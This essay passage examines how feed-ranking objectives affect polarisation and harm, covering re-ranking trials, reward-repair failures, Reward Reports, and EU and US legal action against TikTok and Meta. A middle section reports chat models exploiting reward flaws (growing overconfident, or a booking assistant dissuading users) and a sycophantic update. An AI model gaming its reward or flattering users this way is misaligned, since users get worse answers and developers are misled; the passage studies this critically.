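*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of demotion on X, run without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that sent each feed to the researchers' server, where a language model scored every political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. During the first three days, when the extension changed nothing, about 11% of the posts participants saw were hostile by this definition.

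For the next seven days, in July and August 2024, the extension reordered some people's feeds. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen group, whose exposure fell by 91% compared with a control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted an average of 11 extra hostile posts a day, all consistent with the reader's attitudes, and exposure rose by 23%. The table gives the effects compared with each experiment's control group, on scales from 0 to 100.

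| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the trial | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The effects on warmth are about as large as three years of change in American attitudes. The last survey came a day after the treatment ended, so it doesn't show whether these effects last, and the effects on emotions had already disappeared by then. The first figure in the table is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two experiments produced opposite changes. The *Science* version of *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues,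 2025) reports no detectable difference between the parties.

This worked even though switching people to a chronological feed did not change affective polarisation. A chronological feed changes thousands of things at once, and some of them may cancel out, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking of one kind of post. Someone has to define that kind, though, and their definition included opposition to bipartisanship, which is an opinion people are entitled to hold. Chenyan Jia, who co-led the study, told Northeastern Global News that concerns about censorship led the team not to remove any posts (*New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*). Readers who scrolled far enough could still find the demoted posts.

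The other trial compared three complete rankings. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky, and randomly gave each of them one feed for the eight weeks around the 2024 election:

- an engagement feed, meant to resemble those of X and Meta;
- a chronological feed;
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which demoted people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

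According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

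The diversified feed exposed people to less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed and gave them a more accurate idea of what others found acceptable. After the election, its users also reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. These results are encouraging, but Bluesky's users lean left and the trial lasted two months. The feed also combined three changes, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them mattered, and a platform that copied only one might get less benefit.

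### What calmer feeds cost

In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. This 16% relative difference could easily be chance in a trial of this size, but it would matter a great deal to a company if it were real. The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on the site. The drop was larger when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts and comments altogether, which reduced time on Facebook by about 9%.

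None of these trials measured revenue. If advertising revenue fell in proportion to time spent, a company earning $100 billion a year from advertising would lose $1 billion for every 1% drop in time. It might recover some of this if people who enjoyed the feed more stayed for longer, which it could test with a holdout group. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Replacing hostile political posts with moderate ones might therefore reduce revenue less than showing fewer political posts.

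### How a repair can fail

Once a platform demotes hostile posts, people who write them have a reason to disguise them, for example as irony that a language model misses. Neither trial could detect this, because each changed the feeds of a few thousand readers at most, so writers had almost nothing to gain by adapting. A group could also exploit bridging by posing as moderates from the other side and then approving its own posts. A platform that adopts a new ranking for everyone should expect it to work less well than it did in the trial.

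A repair to a reward can fail even if no person tries to game it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when developers remove one flaw from the reward that trains a chat model. Such rewards often favour long answers, whatever their quality. Developers can subtract points for length, but if the reward has other flaws, such as a preference for confident answers, training will exploit those instead.

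Take three possible answers to a question, again with invented scores.

| Answer | True quality | Bonus for length | Bonus for confidence | Old reward | Reward without length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and careful | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Long and padded | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Short and cocksure | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Under the old reward, the padded answer wins. When the developer removes exactly the length bonus, the overconfident answer wins instead, and quality falls from 4 to 3. She might well miss this if she checks the new reward on answers from the old model. Those answers were mostly careful or padded, so the new reward passes by correctly ranking careful answers above padded ones.

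Lamparth and colleagues produced this failure in a real but small language model with 3 billion parameters. They subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained the model four times at each setting. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

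They sort the possible results of a repair by what happens to true quality and to the flaws that the developer did not target.

| True quality | Other flaws stay the same | Another flaw changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish success, overcorrection and substitution. This holds even if evaluators know the true quality of every answer in the set, because training can lead the model to write answers that the set does not represent. Evaluators can tell the three apart by measuring the other flaws in the trained model's own answers. Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to use the repaired reward to train at least two different models or select among their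 answers, and to report any drift in length, confidence and sycophancy.

None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with this evidence. Some of those repairs may have worked, but their developers haven't shown it. The advice also requires a list of flaws to measure, so it would miss any flaw that nobody listed. In Williams and colleagues' simulated booking chats, the repaired assistant would have passed a test for false claims of success, but it had started talking users out of their trips instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about updating a proxy similarly assumes that the person making each revision knows which neglected interest now matters most.

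### Reward Reports

If repairs can create new faults, later developers need to know what earlier developers changed and why. Gilbert and colleagues propose a six-part Reward Report for this purpose. Existing documents such as model cards, which describe a trained model's uses and test results, are less suited to recording how a system and its surroundings change after release. The table shows what each part of a Reward Report records, with details from the report on BlenderBot 3.

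| Part | What it records | BlenderBot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | Meta AI; no single contact for feedback |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures used to pursue it, oversight metrics and known failures | Users' votes and automatic safety checks; the share of unsafe messages is an oversight metric |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can understand or contest decisions | Users and the general public; no direct recourse beyond voting and comments |
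| Implementation | The reward, data, algorithm and their limits | A reward based on reducing safety risks; no explanation of how users' votes will count against paid workers' labels |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and the standards to meet | Paid workers held chats of 15 messages; users' votes were sparse |
| System maintenance | When to review the report, what triggers an early review, and a log of changes | No public schedule or stated trigger; no updates by January 2023 |

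The documentation of Meta's chatbot is useful in large part because it shows what had not been made public. Meta planned to retrain the chatbot on users' votes but had not disclosed how often it would do so or what would trigger retraining. The evaluation section also records that users were more likely than paid workers to call replies from a smaller version of the chatbot rude, which suggests that tests with paid workers could miss rudeness.

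Lambert and colleagues call the change log the most important feature. Their fullest illustration is the hypothetical freeway controller, whose log runs as follows:

- **October 2020:** The designers describe a system that they have tested only in simulation.
- **January 2021:** The state transport department begins a trial on the road and agrees to meet the cities of Oakland and Berkeley every six weeks.
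- **February:** The controller does worse than the simulation predicted, so the designers extend the stretch of road it plans for from 500 to 800 metres.
- **April:** Officials report that the controller holds up diesel vehicles. They start measuring diesel traffic but leave the reward alone, because accidents and drivers' complaints have not increased.
- **May:** Diesel traffic and congestion at the exit have both fallen significantly. Nobody changes anything.
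- **June:** Residents near Emeryville, a neighbouring city, complain of noise and fumes from diesel vehicles driving through their streets. The cities call an emergency meeting and set up a taskforce.

The log helped officials in June, when they could trace the complaints to a fault they already knew about. But it also provides the best argument against relying on documentation, because officials recorded the fault in April and took ten weeks to act, and they acted because residents were angry. The new oversight metric did not help much either. It covered the exit, where less diesel congestion looked like an improvement, but not the streets where the lorries had gone.

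The invented story shows how the designers of Reward Reports expect them to work, not how well they work. The other published examples are weak evidence of adoption. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the MovieLens report from a published history of the site, and compiled the BlenderBot 3 report themselves with help from Meta's designers. In June 2022 they held a workshop at Brown University to recruit people to write more reports. A better test would be for a company to keep a report on its own product for several years, including entries that embarrass it.

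OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update, published a week after the harm, resembles one such entry, since the company names the reward signal it added and the tests it lacked. A report written before release would have recorded the thumbs-up signal and had a blank space for the sycophancy test, and somebody might have asked why it was blank. But a company that profits from a harmful reward could complete the whole report honestly and keep using the reward. In the freeway example, two cities had an agreed right to contest the controller's performance every six weeks, whereas BlenderBot 3's users could only vote a message down.

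## Legal action over what feeds optimise

A company that profits from a harmful reward may not change it unless a court or regulator requires the change. But most law on online harm concerns content, such as whether a post is illegal and who is responsible for it. In the United States, Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Regulators and plaintiffs who want to challenge a ranking objective have to treat the ranking as the company's own conduct.

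### TikTok and viewing time

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the feed recommends. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole" and says it can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

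The DSA places extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their services create, including how recommender design contributes to those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. The Commission can enforce both duties without showing that any video was illegal. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that harm can build up through repetition even when every video obeys the platform's rules.

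TikTok accepts this point in its 2025 risk report. But Isola notes that it gives a single set of ratings to a broad category that also covers long sessions, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates the category's risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. TikTok supports the lower rating by citing its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Its main safeguard against repetition, however, is to space out videos that are allowed, and the removal figures don't measure how many permitted videos about a subject such as loneliness a user sees.

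The Commission also found TikTok's safeguards ineffective. Users can tap "not interested", but the algorithm gives more weight to how long they watch than to their requests to see less of something, according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed gives a video 0.1 points per second of predicted viewing and subtracts 2 points if the user has asked for fewer videos of that type. A teenager has asked for fewer weight-loss videos but still watches them for 40 seconds each, and she watches cooking videos for 15. If the feed predicts those viewing times, it ranks a weight-loss video, with 2 points, above a cooking video, with 1.5.

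| Video | Points for viewing time | Penalty | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 4.0 | −2 | 2.0 | −2 |
| Cooking | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The weight-loss video ranks higher even though the feed has recorded her request and predicted her behaviour correctly. TikTok could reverse the order by raising the penalty above 2.5 points. The Commission wants a larger change and told TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences and to "disable viewing time as an indicator to recommend content", quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. It also asked for better user controls and regular tests of the algorithm.

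This is an unusually direct demand to change what a feed optimises, but it may not go far enough. TikTok could remove viewing time from the score and still choose the remaining weights by testing which ones keep people watching longest, in which case viewing time would still be the objective. The score would also still count likes, and someone with an eating disorder may like the videos that make it worse. Explicit preferences are an imperfect proxy too, as the re-ranking of tweets showed.

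TikTok denies the findings and said that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented the platform's architecture, according to NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*. The company can now reply and propose changes, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

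### Earlier findings on addictive design

The Commission had already issued two preliminary findings on addictive design in 2026, one against TikTok and one against Meta. Its requests about ranking became more specific with each finding.

| Preliminary finding | Main concern | Change requested to the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 6 February | Features that keep people scrolling | Adapt it |
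| Instagram and Facebook, 10 July | Features that keep people scrolling | Make it less focused on engagement |
| TikTok, 6 November | Repeated videos on harmful themes | Stop using viewing time and rely more on explicit preferences |

The February finding covered infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications as well as the recommender. According to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026), the Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also found that users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools. TikTok called these findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

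The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* describes similar complaints against Meta, including that it had not taken account of information on minors' night-time use. Night-time use would be a good oversight metric, and the Commission is in effect saying that companies with such data must use it when assessing risk.

All three findings are preliminary, and Isola told Stokel-Walker in February that earlier cases had taken a year or more. By July 2026 the Commission had issued only two fines under the DSA, €120 million against X and €200 million against the shopping platform Temu, according to Point.md's *CE*. The same article puts Meta's 2025 revenue at just under $201 billion, so the maximum fine for Meta would be about $12 billion.

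### The Los Angeles verdict

American plaintiffs have mostly relied on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a 20-year-old woman, identified in court as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Duffy reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* that the jury found both companies had been negligent in their designs, knew the designs were dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused her substantial harm. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

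The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta ($2.1 million) and 30% to YouTube ($0.9 million). It then recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, according to AP (2026), and the appeals appear to be pending.

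Lawyers for the plaintiff, Kaley, avoided Section 230 by suing over design features. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) gives infinite scroll and autoplay as examples. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) adds algorithmic recommendations and notifications. Ranking was therefore at issue, but the reported findings concern each platform's design as a whole. They do not establish that changing Instagram's ranking alone would have left Kaley better off.

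This limits how much the verdict can correct a reward. Kaley's was the first of more than 1,500 similar cases to go to trial. A $6 million award in every case would total more than $9 billion, though that outcome is unlikely because each case depends on its own facts. Awards on that scale would give companies a strong reason to change something, but they could switch off autoplay and still rank posts by predicted engagement.

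A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta under the state's consumer protection law. That case centred on children's safety, including Meta's failure to protect them from sexual predators, so it is even less informative about ranking. Meta said it would appeal.

An earlier federal ruling suggests why plaintiffs may find ranking harder to challenge than other features. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed hundreds of cases against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap to proceed but dismissed some claims of defective design. Cybernews' *Meta, Alphabet, ByteDance must face social media addiction lawsuits* reports that she accepted, for example, that a failure to verify users' ages could cause harm distinct from that caused by other people's posts. Ranking is harder to separate from the posts, because ranking a feed means choosing which posts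 to show.

### Meta's settlement with the states

The US states that sued Meta in 2023 challenged the reward more directly. They alleged that Meta's algorithms push users into rabbit holes "in an effort to maximize engagement", according to The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023). The federal trial began in August 2026. Meta, which had denied the allegations throughout, settled in the second week of the trial, before a verdict.

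Meta put the settlement at about $18 billion, while the states described it as up to $17 billion over ten years. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reports that about $12.7 billion is firm and the rest depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar measures and payments. When the parties announced the agreement, it still needed Judge Gonzalez Rogers's approval.

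Most of the terms limit how minors use Facebook and Instagram. They include a default limit of two hours a day, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and no notifications at night or during school hours. Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night-time block. Meta must also hide like counts on minors' posts and give an independent auditor broad access to company information.

The settlement's main term on ranking requires Meta to offer young users a non-personalised feed. Meta can keep the same objective for everyone who does not choose that feed, and few may choose it. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* reports that, according to an internal document shown at the trial, only 1.8% of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature. Parents can make the non-personalised feed the default, which may help more.

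The time limits restrict viewing without changing what the ranking rewards. A night-time block can protect a teenager's sleep by stopping her from watching at two in the morning, and nobody has to measure how much she values that sleep. But during the two hours she is allowed, the feed can still show her whatever best holds her attention.

The settlement also addresses competition between platforms. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the default limit for minors on Meta's apps falls from two hours to one if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps. If Meta acted alone, it would risk losing teenagers to rivals without limits, much as a navigation app that protects side streets may lose drivers. By early November, neither YouTube nor TikTok had joined. Personal-injury and school-district cases against Meta continue.

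### California's laws on addictive feeds

A 2024 California law, SB 976, prohibits platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", meaning personalised ones, without a parent's consent. New York passed a similar law that year.

In September 2025, a federal appeals court rejected most of a challenge to California's SB 976 by NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta. The court did block a requirement to hide likes by default, according to CNA's *California limits on 'addictive' social media feeds for children largely upheld*. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, and a federal judge twice refused to block the law in August 2026. These rulings decided whether California could enforce the law while the cases continue, and they do not finally settle whether it is constitutional.

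A newer law, AB 1709, goes further by barring platforms from offering personalised feeds, autoplay and other addictive features to anyone under 16, although under-16s can keep accounts without them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Infobae's *California prohibirá desde 2027 los feeds personalizados y la reproducción automática* (2026) gives the penalties as up to $50,000 per affected child for intentional violations and $25,000 for negligent ones. A company that deliberately gave 100,000 children a personalised feed could owe up to $5 billion. Only California's attorney general and local public prosecutors can enforce the law.

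AB 1709 defines an addictive feed by the information it uses, not by what it optimises. The definition covers any feed that recommends or prioritises users' posts based on the viewer's history, profile or other lasting information about the viewer or their devices. A feed that showed every teenager the day's most-liked posts would apparently be legal, even though it rewards only engagement, while one that used a teenager's saved answers about which videos she was glad to have watched would apparently be illegal. The attorney general can restrict further features by regulation, so what is legal may change.

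California's approach is easier to enforce than the Commission's. An inspector can check whether two children with different histories see different posts, but finding out what a ranking optimises requires the weights and the metrics that engineers used to choose them. However, the ban removes the benefits of personalisation. Google says its recommendations help young people find videos suitable for their age, and a good feed might steer a child away from posts that upset her.

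Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate lawsuits against California's AB 1709 on 4 November 2026, in San Jose, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Atkins (2026) reports in *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits* that on 3 December the state's lawyers told a federal judge it would not voluntarily delay enforcement and argued that the companies had waited too long to sue. Da Costa points out in *Meta, Google, and TikTok Sue California Over Teen Social Media Law* that a win for one company would probably not protect the others. If only TikTok won, it might be free to personalise its feed for 15-year-olds while YouTube was not.

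### Whether ranking is speech

The companies argue that choosing and arranging posts is editorial judgement, which the First Amendment protects. TikTok compares its feed to the selections bookshops and television networks make, according to Boston 25 News' *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*. Few people would want a state to decide which books a shop puts in its window, and a government that could dictate ranking weights could use them to make its critics' posts harder to find.

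*Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge in the August ruling on SB 976 called a personalised feed a "mirror" of the user's own interests. On this view, the company expresses nothing by showing people what their behaviour suggests they will watch. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in that case, argues in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that the ruling already answers the lawsuits against AB 1709.

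A feed is only partly a mirror of its user. Its predictions reflect the user's behaviour, but the company decides how much each kind of behaviour counts, as Twitter did when it changed the weight on replies.

Choosing a ranking weight does not necessarily express an opinion. A company makes something like an editor's judgement when it demotes insults because it thinks they are bad for public debate, but it may have no opinion about the posts if it keeps whichever weights produce the most viewing time. The appeals court held in 2025 that whether a feed is expressive depends heavily on the facts, which leaves room for this distinction. If courts adopt it, companies that rank purely for engagement would have the weakest claim to free-speech protection.

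A related objection concerns Section 230. In the Techdirt article, Mike Masnick asks readers to imagine an Instagram that shows only videos of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, even with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, and concludes that the harm comes from the content. The legal scholar Eric Goldman likewise calls the line between design and content illusory.

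Masnick's example shows that the features are harmless without interesting content, but ranking could still make a difference when the content is interesting. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed was less angry. Ranking can therefore contribute to harm even if other people wrote every post. Whether Section 230 should shield a platform from liability for that contribution is a separate legal question.

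### Disputed evidence of harm

Meta told the Los Angeles jury that Kaley's difficult childhood had caused her problems, and YouTube said its records showed she used the site only briefly each day. Her lawyer replied that a difficult childhood gave the companies more reason to protect her, and that she often watched YouTube without logging in. A jury can reasonably decide such a dispute about one person, but its verdict isn't evidence of how often feeds harm teenagers.

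Researchers disagree about how much social media affects teenagers' mental health in general. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing across three large surveys. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied that such figures combine social media with television and other uses, and girls with boys. They found a stronger link between social media and poor mental health among girls. Both analyses rely on correlations, so neither rules out the possibility that unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

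Even if social media harms teenagers, the ranking objective may not be responsible. Teenagers on Instagram may get messages from bullies and see photographs of friends' parties, and both would still happen with a chronological feed. The experiments on engagement ranking better isolate the feed's effect, but their participants were adults.

The proof required depends on the legal route. Kaley had to show that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her own injuries. The Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a risk, but not that the feed made any particular person ill. That seems a reasonable way to act before the science is settled, particularly when companies hold much of the relevant data. But a confirmed breach would not prove how much harm the feed had done.

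### Smaller services and age checks

Masnick also warns that small platforms will suffer most if courts treat every way of presenting posts as a product design. Any forum has to put its posts in some order, even if it only shows the newest first. In 2025, Meta took in $6 million in revenue about every 16 minutes, but an award of that size could close a small service, and so could the cost of defending a case it won.

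This objection is strongest against negligence suits, because a plaintiff can sue a service of any size. The DSA's duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply only to very large platforms. AB 1709 applies where personalised feeds or other addictive features are a significant part of the service, so it probably wouldn't cover a forum that shows everyone the newest posts first.

Age limits also affect adults, whom the law is not meant to restrict, because a platform that can give personalised feeds only to people aged 16 or over has to establish adults' ages too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warns that this could mean collecting more personal information and could threaten anonymity online, according to Mint's *Meta, Google and TikTok sue California over new law*. A companion law, AB 1856, is meant to limit the intrusion by having a device's operating system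 report only which of four age bands the user belongs to. A rule about the feed's objective, such as the Commission's request to stop using viewing time, could apply to users of every age, so it would need no age check.
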